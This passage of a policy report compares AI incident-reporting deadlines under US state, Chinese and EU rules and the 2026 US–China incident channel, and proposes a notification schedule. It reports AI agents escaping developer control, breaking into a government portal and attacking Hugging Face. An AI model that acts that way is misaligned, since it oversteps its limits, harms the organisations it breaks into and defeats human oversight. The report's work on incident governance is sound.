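None of the American state laws requires a developer to update its first report, though it "may" file an amended one if it learns more. New York might go further, because its new AI office could require follow-up reports by rule, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a page on a bill-tracking site. For now, a developer would not have to report again even if an incident turned out to be much worse than first reported, although it may not knowingly mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Under CIRCIA, by contrast, operators would have to send a supplement promptly whenever substantial new or different information emerged, until they told CISA that the incident was over.

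Under Article 23 of the European NIS2 directive, organisations report in stages. The 24-hour warning has to state only, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notice adds a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces that would help others recognise the same attack. The final report gives the probable cause and the measures taken. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead, then submits the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

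When an incident involves an AI agent, a foreign government would most want to know whether somebody caused it on purpose and whether it affects their country. The two questions in the 24-hour warning are close to these, and an organisation can answer "we don't know yet" to both and still meet the deadline.

The code of practice asks for more in the first report, which has to cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the firm's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Firms have two days to assemble this, but they only have to report to the best of their knowledge, may approximate the dates and can state which facts they do not yet have. Analysis of the root cause, and of near-misses that might be connected, can wait for later reports.

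If a firm reports a cyber breach on day 5 after learning of its model's involvement and resolves it on day 100, the code would require interim reports by days 33, 61 and 89 and a final report by day 160. An organisation under NIS2 with an incident of the same length would send a warning on day 1, a fuller notice on day 3, a progress report around day 33 and a final report around day 130. Neither schedule suits an agent that moves to new machines every few hours. Regulators wrote both schedules to learn from incidents, and four weeks is a reasonable interval for that purpose.

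The code treats an incident as resolved when the firm has taken steps to repair the harm and reduce the risk, so the firm effectively decides when the 60 days begin. It also lets a firm add similar incidents to the report on the first one, provided it meets the first one's deadlines. This would help if an agent broke into many organisations in a week, because the firm could add each victim to the existing report instead of filing a new one.

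### From the firm to the other government

European law requires national authorities to tell others about incidents reported to them. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, they must immediately notify the European Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. Under NIS2, authorities must inform other affected member states without undue delay. NIS2 is the only rule compared here that already obliges one government to warn another directly, though only among allies that share a court.

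American state laws make it optional for state offices to pass reports on. California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general "may" send them to the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Illinois uses nearly the same words. New York allows its office to send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. None of the three laws sets a deadline for passing reports on. In China, reports go through CAC's provincial offices and the ministries that supervise critical infrastructure, which must pass them on to Beijing within an hour.

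Suppose a US–China accord required each government to notify the other within 24 hours of learning about an incident. The table shows the latest that a notice could lawfully reach the other government, counted from when the firm recognises a reportable incident. It allows Chinese agencies one hour for their part of the process.

| Law that binds the firm | Firm to authority | Authority to national government | Government to government | Total |
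|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 360 hours | No limit | 24 hours | At least 384 hours (16 days) |
| New York or Illinois | 72 hours | No limit | 24 hours | At least 96 hours (4 days) |
| China, most operators | 4 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 29 hours |
| China, critical infrastructure | 1 hour | 1 hour | 24 hours | 26 hours |

California gives firms 90 times as long to report as China gives most operators. In January 2027 the gap will shrink to a factor of 18 for a developer covered by all three state laws, because it will also have to meet the 72-hour limits. Shortening the accord's deadline from 24 hours to six would cut the total reporting time in China by more than half but hardly affect the American total.

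These comparisons can make both American and Chinese reporting rules look stricter than they are. The American totals assume that someone has been hurt, because otherwise the law may not require a report. The Chinese totals apply to the operator of a damaged network, which includes an AI developer only if its own systems are damaged. The totals therefore describe somewhat different incidents. If the same agent escaped from an American and a Chinese developer, the gap between their deadlines might be smaller than the totals suggest, or neither developer might have to report.

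The difference in deadlines could also cause mistrust. A Chinese official used to hearing from operators within four hours may doubt that Washington knew nothing for two weeks, and could mistake an honest late notice for concealment. American officials could also doubt Beijing, because a short domestic deadline means that Beijing will know about an incident, but not that it will tell anyone else. They could cite the Wuhan outbreak as an example.

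A foreign regulator may learn of an incident before the company's own government does. An American cloud company with data centres in China might have to tell the CAC about a serious incident there within four hours, while no American law required it to tell the federal government. The European AI Office could hear about a break-in by a Californian firm's model after five days, ten days before the firm's deadline for reporting it to California.

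Firms can warn foreign victims directly without waiting for any of this, but Chinese firms may face a legal obstacle. China's 2021 regulations forbid giving undisclosed information about security flaws in network products to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American hospital through an unpublished flaw, the developer might be allowed to describe the flaw to the software's maker but not to the hospital. An accord would need to settle this, probably with an exemption for notices to victims.

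A federal rule could fix many of the problems with American reporting deadlines, and the state laws already allow for one. California and New York may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own, and developers who follow it then comply with state law too. New York also requires copies of the reports at the same time, and Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits. If the White House turns its October 2026 demand for immediate disclosure into a binding rule with a specific deadline, developers might not have to meet separate federal and state deadlines.

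Until then the US government depends on what firms report voluntarily. They do report a good deal, and the best-documented break-ins of 2026 came to light partly because OpenAI chose to publish. But a government that promises to notify another state within 24 hours needs more than voluntary reports.

### Whether very short deadlines produce better reports

PwC, which sells advice on meeting such rules, describes the Chinese deadlines as pushing the limits of companies' readiness. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the reports that the CAC receives. Older rules in other fields provide better, though indirect, evidence.

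American nuclear plants offer the closest thing to a test, because they have worked under both shorter and longer limits. They must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when certain events occur, and for years many of these calls were due within one or four hours. In 2000 the commission extended the limit to eight hours for a number of events, as part of a revision meant to cut reports of little safety significance, but kept the one-hour limit for declared emergencies. After decades of very short deadlines, the commission had concluded that they were justified only for the worst events. Plants can also withdraw a notification if later analysis shows that the event was not reportable, and they often do.

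Since May 2018, the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, has given organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. That September James Dipple-Johnstone, then deputy head of the UK regulator, said its breach line was getting about 500 calls a week, and roughly a third of the callers decided after a conversation that they had nothing to report. He also complained of incomplete reports and of firms that over-reported as a precaution. The duty was new for most of these organisations, so unfamiliar rules and fear of fines may explain the calls and unnecessary reports better than the 72-hour deadline does.

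Early disclosures under American stock market rules also suggest that companies report out of fear of penalties. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Several companies disclosed incidents before making that decision, when the four days had not yet begun. In May 2024 an SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to file such early disclosures under a different heading, so that investors could tell which incidents were important. A firm that can be fined for failing to report, but not for reporting needlessly, will tend to report even when the deadline is long. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it has no penalty for reporting too much.

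A simple model shows how much the length of the deadline alone might affect the number of reports. Suppose a firm's monitors raise 50 serious-looking alerts a month, one of them real, and its investigators clear half of the remaining false ones every 12 hours. The firm must report every alert it has not cleared by the deadline.

| Deadline from the alert | False reports a month | Real reports a month |
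|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 39 | 1 |
| 24 hours | 12 | 1 |
| 72 hours | Fewer than 1 | 1 |

A 72-hour deadline removes nearly all the false reports but delays the real one by 68 hours. If an agent is still moving between hospitals, that delay could matter more than the 39 false reports. The result depends heavily on how quickly investigators clear alerts, and the rate used here is invented. A firm that needed two days to clear half its alerts would still send about 17 false reports a month under the 72-hour deadline.

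A firm's own government can handle 12 false reports a month fairly easily, because it can telephone the engineers and has no reason to mistake a faulty test for an attack. A rival government has much less patience and fewer people to call. This is a good reason to make the domestic deadline shorter than the accord's, so that officials can weed out false alarms before they notify other states. China's rules come close to this, because operators report within hours and the regulator then decides what to do. American law currently does the opposite, giving firms the most time and setting aside none for officials to check the reports.

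NIS2 avoids part of the trade-off between speed and accuracy by requiring very little in the early report. The 24-hour warning contains only two answers, which leaves little room for error, and the fuller notice two days later can withdraw the warning. NIS2 also provides that notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability, and the code of practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without protection of this kind, a short deadline mainly leads organisations to involve their lawyers sooner.

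Data on AI incidents themselves should start to appear in 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's emergency office to produce its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January that year. The report will contain anonymised totals and may not include how long each firm took to report. Few events meet the state's definition, so the total could well be zero.

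## The US–China channel for AI incidents agreed in September 2026

Domestic law largely determines how soon the US or Chinese government learns of an AI incident. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about such incidents. By mid-November they had not published what would trigger a notice, how soon it would be due, who would staff the channel or whether the receiver would have to reply. The lack of a published duty to reply may be the most serious gap, because China has several times left American calls unanswered in a crisis.

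### From trade talks to an agreement

The channel grew out of trade diplomacy. President Trump visited China in May 2026, and the following week Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026).

On 20 September, four days before President Xi Jinping arrived at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, the subject Beijing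 has most consistently wanted to reopen.

The two sides described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC that both governments had already agreed to a hotline or "incident line", according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) on ifeng, a Hong Kong broadcaster's website. The readout from Xinhua, China's state news agency, listed AI among the topics but did not address the American proposal. On 24 September China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the existing "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

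Both governments announced the channel in statements on Saturday 26 September, after the summit. China's foreign ministry issued a one-page statement, which the Associated Press called "light on details" in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Both governments' statements describe a channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House expected the dialogue to meet again "by November" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China scheduled the next meeting for November.

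The two governments use different terms for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Chinese statement kept the usual term and announced a "China–U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless for now because American agencies use the new term as a synonym, but it could matter in an agreement with binding duties. A government that did not want to report a stray coding agent could argue that an agent of ordinary ability is not a super intelligence, so no notice is due.

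At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If an AI agent breaks into a military network, the incident could fall under either the memorandum or the AI channel, and an official unsure which line to use may lose time finding out. An accord could avoid this delay by treating a notice on one line as a notice on both.

### "Promptly" and the November meetings

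Bessent discussed the channel again on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. He spoke of a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, and of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

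Bessent's only public remark on timing was that the warnings would be prompt. According to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the channel is meant to ensure that either side can warn the other *jishi*, which can mean "promptly" or "in time". "Promptly" has the same weakness as "immediately" in the 1971 agreement, because it does not specify which event the warning must follow. Bessent's wording is also weaker than the 1971 text because the channel would only ensure that each side can warn the other, whereas the Soviet and American governments undertook to do so.

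Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit. Xi said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent announced the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither leader is reported to have announced a deadline for incident notices.

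The understanding on human control could still affect how well notification works, because a notice can prevent a misreading only if people take time to decide how to respond. If a machine could retaliate on its own, even a very fast notice might come too late.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, and Taiwan's United Daily News reported on preparations for its agenda and participants. As of early December there appeared to be no public account of the meeting, so it is unclear whether it took place or what it settled. Relations had cooled. Washington had tightened its curbs on Chinese firms that rent computing power from data centres in other countries, and Beijing called this "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi still expected to meet in Miami in December.

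### What would trigger a notice

The experts VOA interviewed in the autumn expected different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious harm. The American proposal of September set the threshold at national security events. The table applies these triggers to three incidents that an agent might cause in the other country.

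| Trigger | Agent probes hospital servers but does not get in | Agent reads files on a government portal | Agent's accidental attack closes a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access (Triolo) | No notice | Notice | Notice |
| Serious harm (Chan) | No notice | No notice | Notice |
| National security event (US proposal) | Unclear | Possibly | Probably |

The middle column resembles the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. If Australia and the United States had had an accord that required reports only of serious harm, Washington would have had nothing to report about what OpenAI's agent did, however short the deadline. Triolo's trigger would have covered the break-in. Unauthorised access is also quicker to establish than harm, because the firm can see the access in its own logs once it has traced the agent, while the harm may be visible only to the victim.

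None of the triggers clearly covers the first column, although a government might mistake repeated probing from abroad for preparation for an attack. A trigger that included attempts would cover it, but automated probing is so common on the internet that an accord would have to limit the duty to report to attempts by an agent that had escaped its developer's control.

Melanie Sisson, a security specialist at Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is important to a government choosing a response, but a first notice should not depend on it, because the sender may not yet know which kind of incident it is dealing with. The notice should therefore allow for "unexplained" incidents, as the 1971 agreement did.

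### Who would answer

Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson says communication should quickly reach the two leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Technical staff can judge whether a list of addresses makes sense, but they also need a rule, such as Sisson's, for when to alert someone more senior.

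The officials who negotiated the channel are economic policymakers. Bessent runs the US Treasury, He Lifeng leads the Chinese side of the trade talks, and China's commerce ministry has placed the AI dialogue under those talks. In both countries, firms report AI incidents to other offices. If the Treasury runs the US end of the channel, every US notice will have to go through it from another office before being sent to China.

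Working hours are another difficulty. Beijing is 12 hours ahead of Washington in summer and 13 in winter, so nine-to-five working days in the two capitals never overlap. A notice sent from Washington at 09:00 on a Friday in July arrives in Beijing at 21:00. If staff there open messages only in office hours, it waits 60 hours, until Monday morning. To avoid this, each side has to staff a desk around the clock. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or five or six allowing for leave and illness. Both governments can easily afford this, but neither has announced such a desk.

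Other experts doubt the talks can go much further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argued that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He still saw value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

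The limit McGuire describes may apply more to shared rules for AI development than to incident notices. A deadline for reporting accidents would not require either country to slow down or share its technology, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a much more sensitive duty in 1971 while they were competing in nuclear weapons. However, the September agreement contained no deadline, which is some evidence for McGuire's view.

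### What each side is reluctant to give away

Trump has made clear that he does not want to share America's technological lead with China. In September he was also reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing that lead, although after Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, 2026). Notifying China of an incident can conflict with protecting that lead, because a full explanation of how an American agent escaped would show Beijing what the model can do and perhaps which security flaw it found. China also has secrets to protect, and it has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data (Anews, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

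Beijing complains that Washington asks for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of AI hardware. On 12 November, an editorial in China Daily, a state newspaper, called this a contradiction and urged the United States not to politicise technology. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said before the summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

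The complaint has some merit. A Chinese official who reports that a Chinese agent has broken into an American company gives the US government evidence it could use to justify the next round of chip controls. Treasury Secretary Bessent gave such officials little reason to report when he told CNBC on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. The best documented break-ins of 2026 involved American models. If Bessent assumes that Chinese models are behind every attack, a notice admitting to an accident might simply confirm his opinion, and he might not believe that it was unintentional.

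The United States would reply that chips are a separate matter and that a channel made to wait for agreement on exports would never open. China did accept the channel with chip controls off the table, but it is less certain that the channel would survive a serious dispute. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled or suspended eight forms of dialogue, including talks between military commanders and on climate change. A channel that is part of the trade negotiations could stop in the same way if they broke down.

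Two provisions would make reporting less risky for both sides. The first notice could leave out the model's design and capabilities and give only times, addresses, the steps taken to stop the agent and whether anybody ordered its actions. The governments could also agree not to use a notice as grounds for sanctions or export controls. Neither side could fully trust that promise, but both would have a reason to keep it, because breaking it would probably end the flow of notices.

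### The record of crisis calls

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but several attempts to communicate in a crisis failed or took days.

| Event | What American officials tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999: US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington calls an error | President Clinton tries to phone President Jiang Zemin to apologise | Jiang takes the call six days later |
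| April 2001: a US surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot | The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, phones his Chinese military contacts | No answer; a Chinese diplomat meets him that evening |
| October 2020 and January 2021: Chinese officers fear an American attack | General Mark Milley phones General Li Zuocheng to reassure him | Li takes both calls |
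| February 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asks for a secure call with his counterpart | Beijing declines |

Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotlines had rung for hours in empty rooms. The table suggests that the problem is only partly technical. In 2023 Beijing received the request and refused it, and its defence ministry said American conduct had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. The silence in 2001 may have had more to do with authority, because a Chinese officer who answers before the leadership has settled its position risks saying the wrong thing.

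Some Chinese officials also object to crisis lines in principle. They argue that a line makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, and have compared it to a seat belt for a speeding driver. The objection is somewhat persuasive for patrols, which Washington chooses to conduct. It is much weaker for AI accidents, since no government plans them and a Chinese AI agent could cause the next one.

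Jiang, Prueher's contacts and Austin's counterpart all failed to take calls just after China had suffered a loss it blamed on the United States, whereas Li took Milley's calls when nothing had yet happened. Four episodes are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern is worrying because Beijing would be in much the same position if an American AI agent had just broken into a Chinese hospital. Washington would be calling, as Clinton was, to say that it was an accident, and Chinese leaders might not want to hear it.

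The balloon also resembles a stray AI agent. It entered American airspace on 28 January 2023. The United States raised it with a Chinese diplomat on the evening of 1 February, and on 3 February China said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. China gave this explanation only after the United States had found the balloon, and took about two days to do so. By then the US secretary of state was postponing a visit to Beijing.

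China can also give early notice when it chooses to. In September 2024 it told Washington in advance that it would test a long-range missile over the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice as a way to reduce misunderstanding. But giving notice of a planned test is easy, because the sender knows the details beforehand and has nothing to apologise for.

### Why a notice needs an acknowledgement

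A sender who gets no answer to a notice cannot tell why. The message may not have arrived, it may be sitting in an inbox, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did, or the leaders may have read it and chosen not to reply. Each case calls for a different next step. If the message never arrived, the sender should try another route at once, but if the leaders are debating it, pressing them might make matters worse. An acknowledgement rules out the first two possibilities, and with a time limit for acknowledging, the sender knows when to stop waiting.

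Without a limit on how long a notice can go unread, it can arrive on time and still be useless. A notice sent within a 24-hour deadline could then wait 60 hours over a weekend before anyone reads it, and only the receiver can shorten that delay.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that nobody with authority sees a message within an hour. With no duty to acknowledge, the sender would not know that this had happened. If the receiver has to acknowledge within an hour, a sender who hears nothing can try a second route, such as the military line, and then a third, such as the embassy. If each route has the same 20 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. The sender could use all three routes from the beginning, but then every doubtful alert would reach generals and ambassadors, who would soon learn to ignore them.

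The calculation holds when nobody is there to answer, but not when a government refuses to. A government that decides not to talk will stop answering on every route at once, as Beijing seems to have done in February 2023. The best remedy is to ask only for a brief acknowledgement, which can consist of the time, the name or code of the officer on duty and the reference number of the notice. The accord can include a standing clause that an acknowledgement does not imply acceptance of the sender's account. A duty officer could then send one without consulting anybody, even on a day when no minister would take a call. A substantive reply, for instance on whether the receiver's networks show signs of the agent, can follow under a separate deadline.

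The acknowledgement has to come from a person, because an automatic receipt, though faster still, would prove only that a computer was on. The test messages that Washington and Moscow exchanged every hour had the same limitation. The two desks would need to practice regularly with harmless messages, which would also be an easy way to build the habit of talking that the Institute for Security and Technology recommends.

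A receiving government might still object that once it acknowledges a report, it can no longer claim not to have known about the incident. That is true, and it may be the main reason to expect resistance. But the acknowledgement also lets the sender show that the receiver knew, and since either country may be the sender next time, both have some interest in the rule.

A deadline for acknowledging a report also avoids the main problem with deadlines for sending one, because those nearly always run from an event the other state cannot see, such as an internal meeting. An acknowledgement is due a fixed time after delivery, which both states can log to the second, so the sender knows at once if the deadline has been missed.

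## A schedule of notices for an AI accord, tested on the cases

A deadline for acknowledging a notice is easy to enforce because both governments can see when the notice arrives, but a deadline for the notice itself has to run from events inside firms and ministries. In most of the cases, messages went out soon after somebody decided to send them. The delay built up earlier, while nobody had noticed the incident or people who knew about it argued or kept investigating. Updates also tended to lag behind the first notice, as after the Wuhan outbreak, the Fukushima accident and the attack on Hugging Face.

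The cases differ in how long a notice stays useful. If an agent is still moving between networks, a list of its addresses is out of date within hours. A flaw in a government website remains dangerous until the owner repairs it, so a notice a month later still helps. A slight decline in the quality of a model's answers may go on for weeks before it matters to anyone abroad. A single deadline for all three would be too late for the agent or needlessly early for the decline.

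### Published proposals on timing

Most proposals for a US–China channel set no deadline. An exception is *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an unsigned and undated policy memo that would have governments report within 48 hours of an incident. It covers incidents that kill or seriously harm more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or seriously breach or disrupt critical infrastructure for over an hour. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential. Each report would include the model card (a developer's description of its model) and describe the nature of the failure, the incident's impact, whether the incident is contained and the next steps.

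A deadline counted from the incident doesn't work when the incident is discovered late. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal on 19 June, so a notice would have been due on 21 June, up to 52 days before OpenAI knew of the break-in. The break-in would probably not have met the memo's thresholds, however. Requiring a model card is also awkward, because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and it may not have had a card.

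Other proposals call for fast notice but set no deadline. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggests an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the 1971 agreement. In one of his scenarios, China learns that an AI system from a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments may have "only minutes" to act together. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls for an "AI red phone" for sharing urgent safety concerns in real time. It also urged American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese side ask questions.

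MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), two writers at Brookings, propose much less in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They argue that the dialogue should consist of regular meetings between technical experts rather than negotiations, "perhaps" with a commitment to make contact between meetings when something urgent happens.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, takes a position between these. Its paper *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a formal but voluntary channel for sudden events only. It notes that the existing line between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which makes it useless for an incident involving a fast-moving AI agent. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren of the same institute, proposes a standing dialogue to work out the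 notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. That probably explains much of the silence about deadlines, because a deadline has to run from an agreed event. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) concentrates on how the United States and China could compare their methods of testing models, and on what they should keep to themselves.

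Proposals for domestic reporting are more precise. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), for example, would require developers to notify their own government immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. It defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the "national security case" that a developer would have to write before releasing a model. The definition doesn't require a victim, so a firm could apply it on the first day.

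### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. Each number is a judgement supported by at least one of the cases. Each first-notice deadline means "immediately, and in any case within" the stated time, and covers both the firm's report to its government and that government's notice to the other state. The firm gets two-thirds of the time and its government gets the rest, so both countries would need domestic laws that match this split.

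| Kind of incident | Trigger | Starting point | First notice | Acknowledgement | Interim reports | Events that force an early update | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-speed | An agent gets past its limits and may have reached systems in the other country | The automatic stop, or the first alert that staff cannot clear | 6 hours | 1 hour | Every 12 hours until a day passes without activity, then weekly | New target or copy; injury; new finding on cause or owner; planned action that changes the risk | 45 days after the first notice |
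| Slow-developing | Confirmed rise above a filed baseline; second incident in a year with the same apparent cause; or a model withdrawn for its behaviour | The event that meets the trigger | 72 hours | 24 hours | Every 14 days | Sharp worsening; another model or service affected; injury | 30 days after the rate returns to normal |
| Late-discovered | Records show that an agent may have entered systems in the other country | The first such record that staff find | 24 hours | 1 hour | Weekly | Sign that the agent is still active; personal data reached; injury | 30 days after the first notice |

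An early update is due within the same time as the first notice, which is six hours for a machine-speed incident. Any agent that may still be active falls under the machine-speed deadlines, even if it broke in months ago.

A six-hour limit gives the firm four hours to report to its government and the government two hours to notify the other state. Four hours is the limit China already sets for most network operators, and OpenAI now expects its staff to clear an alert or pause the agents within an hour. Two hours is generous for the government, since a short hotline message could reach Moscow in five minutes in the 1970s. In the invented case of the hospital servers, the first alert came at 20:00 on Monday, so the notice would have been due by 02:00 on Tuesday, twelve hours before the hospitals noticed the probing. With a 24-hour limit, it could have arrived six hours after they noticed, when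 officials in country B might already have been discussing whether the probing was an attack.

A firm can take a day to report an incident it discovers late, because the agent has usually stopped. OpenAI showed in July that it could report a software flaw to a supplier within a day. The time runs from the first record because OpenAI spent at least 29 days finishing its Medicare investigation before it wrote to the Australians. If a review of old logs finds many cases, the firm can report them in a single list.

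The 72-hour limit for slow-developing incidents gives engineers time to check that the software counting the errors hasn't itself failed. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published a statement about two days after seeing the problem, so three days is realistic.

It is debatable whether the schedule should cover gradual changes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy leaves them out because they call for sustained work on the model rather than an emergency response. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. If so, a channel only for sudden events would miss the early signs. Making every continuing harm reportable would also be a mistake because, as Gomez and colleagues note, a harm that is always present in many countries would permanently meet a cross-border trigger, making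 the trigger meaningless. The schedule therefore requires an abnormal change.

Trend reports could go to the regular dialogue instead of the incident desk. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, separates information sharing, which is continuous and depends on relationships, from incident reporting, which a specific event triggers. A trend report has features of both. But the AI dialogue met in September 2026 and was next due in November, so a trend report could wait two months for a meeting.

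The one-hour acknowledgement is a response to the Medicare case, in which OpenAI's email sat unread for 35.5 hours. Acknowledgement of a trend report can wait until the next working day. A 24-hour limit for trend reports also matches draft European guidance under the AI Act, which expects firms to answer the authorities within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields. Under the same guidance, if an organisation using an AI system reports an incident to the provider and hears nothing for 24 hours, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. An accord could similarly let a government that receives no acknowledgement warn the likely victims directly.

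The attack on Hugging Face lasted at least 58 hours. If a first notice had gone out after six hours, 12-hourly reports would have produced four updates during the attack, and daily reports only two. Weekly reports on late-discovered incidents would have produced four messages during the 29 days when OpenAI was silent. For gradual changes, the two-week interval is based on the faults in Claude. The first fault affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model at the start of August and 16 percent in the worst hour 26 days later. A firm reporting every four weeks, the interval in the European code of practice, could have sent no report during the whole deterioration.

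OpenAI published its full report on Hugging Face 37 days after it recognised its own role, so a 45-day deadline is feasible. The deadline for an escaped agent runs from the first notice because nobody can prove that the last copy is gone, and a firm could otherwise postpone its report indefinitely by declining to call the incident over. If the investigation is unfinished on the due date, the sender files a progress report and sets a new date. The duty to correct a final report has no time limit, because corrections can come years later. American regulators changed their account of the 2010 flash crash almost five years after it happened.

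### Notices sent before anyone knows the cause

If a state waits to learn the cause before sending its first notice, the notice will usually be late, so the form has to accept "unknown" as an answer. The form could have six fields: when the event happened, what the agent did, which addresses and accounts it touched, whether it is still active, whether anybody ordered its actions, and how sure the sender is that the agent is its own. For the last field, a choice of "possible", "probable" or "confirmed" would be enough.

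Whether a state must send a notice should not depend on its intentions. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their escalation criteria because people can rarely establish it when they first sort an incident. The health regulations likewise require notice of an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

The US–China channel, as Bessent described it, may be too narrow. In November he said it would let each country notify the other of serious incidents involving *its* models, according to Report. That wording would not cover a government whose hospitals are under attack from an unknown agent, or one that has spotted a third country's system misbehaving, as in Ruhl's scenario. An accord should let either side report an event with an unknown or foreign source. It should also let either side ask "Is this yours?" and require an answer within 24 hours, as WHO can require of a state.

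The answering government should list what it has checked. "We have asked four of our six largest developers to search their logs for these addresses and found nothing so far" is much more useful than "no". It also gives the asking government a reason to follow up about the other two.

A notice marked "possible" would need a second deadline, by which the sender must confirm it, withdraw it or say that the question is still open. In the invented case the engineers took 30 hours to trace the traffic to their own agent, so a 72-hour deadline seems fair. American nuclear plants routinely withdraw notifications, and an accord should encourage the same habit. The withdrawal would give a reason, such as a faulty monitor, and the two governments would agree not to hold withdrawn notices against each other.

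Corrections cause more trouble than withdrawals, because the receiver may already have acted on the wrong fact. OpenAI took a week to correct the impression that it was about to release the prototype. The schedule would have required a correction within six hours of somebody noticing the mistake. Each report would carry a number and mark the entries that have changed, so the receiver would not have to compare two long documents. When a change is gradual, the schedule would not let the sender close the incident in its first notice, as Anthropic in effect did in September 2025.

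### Three cases on the schedule

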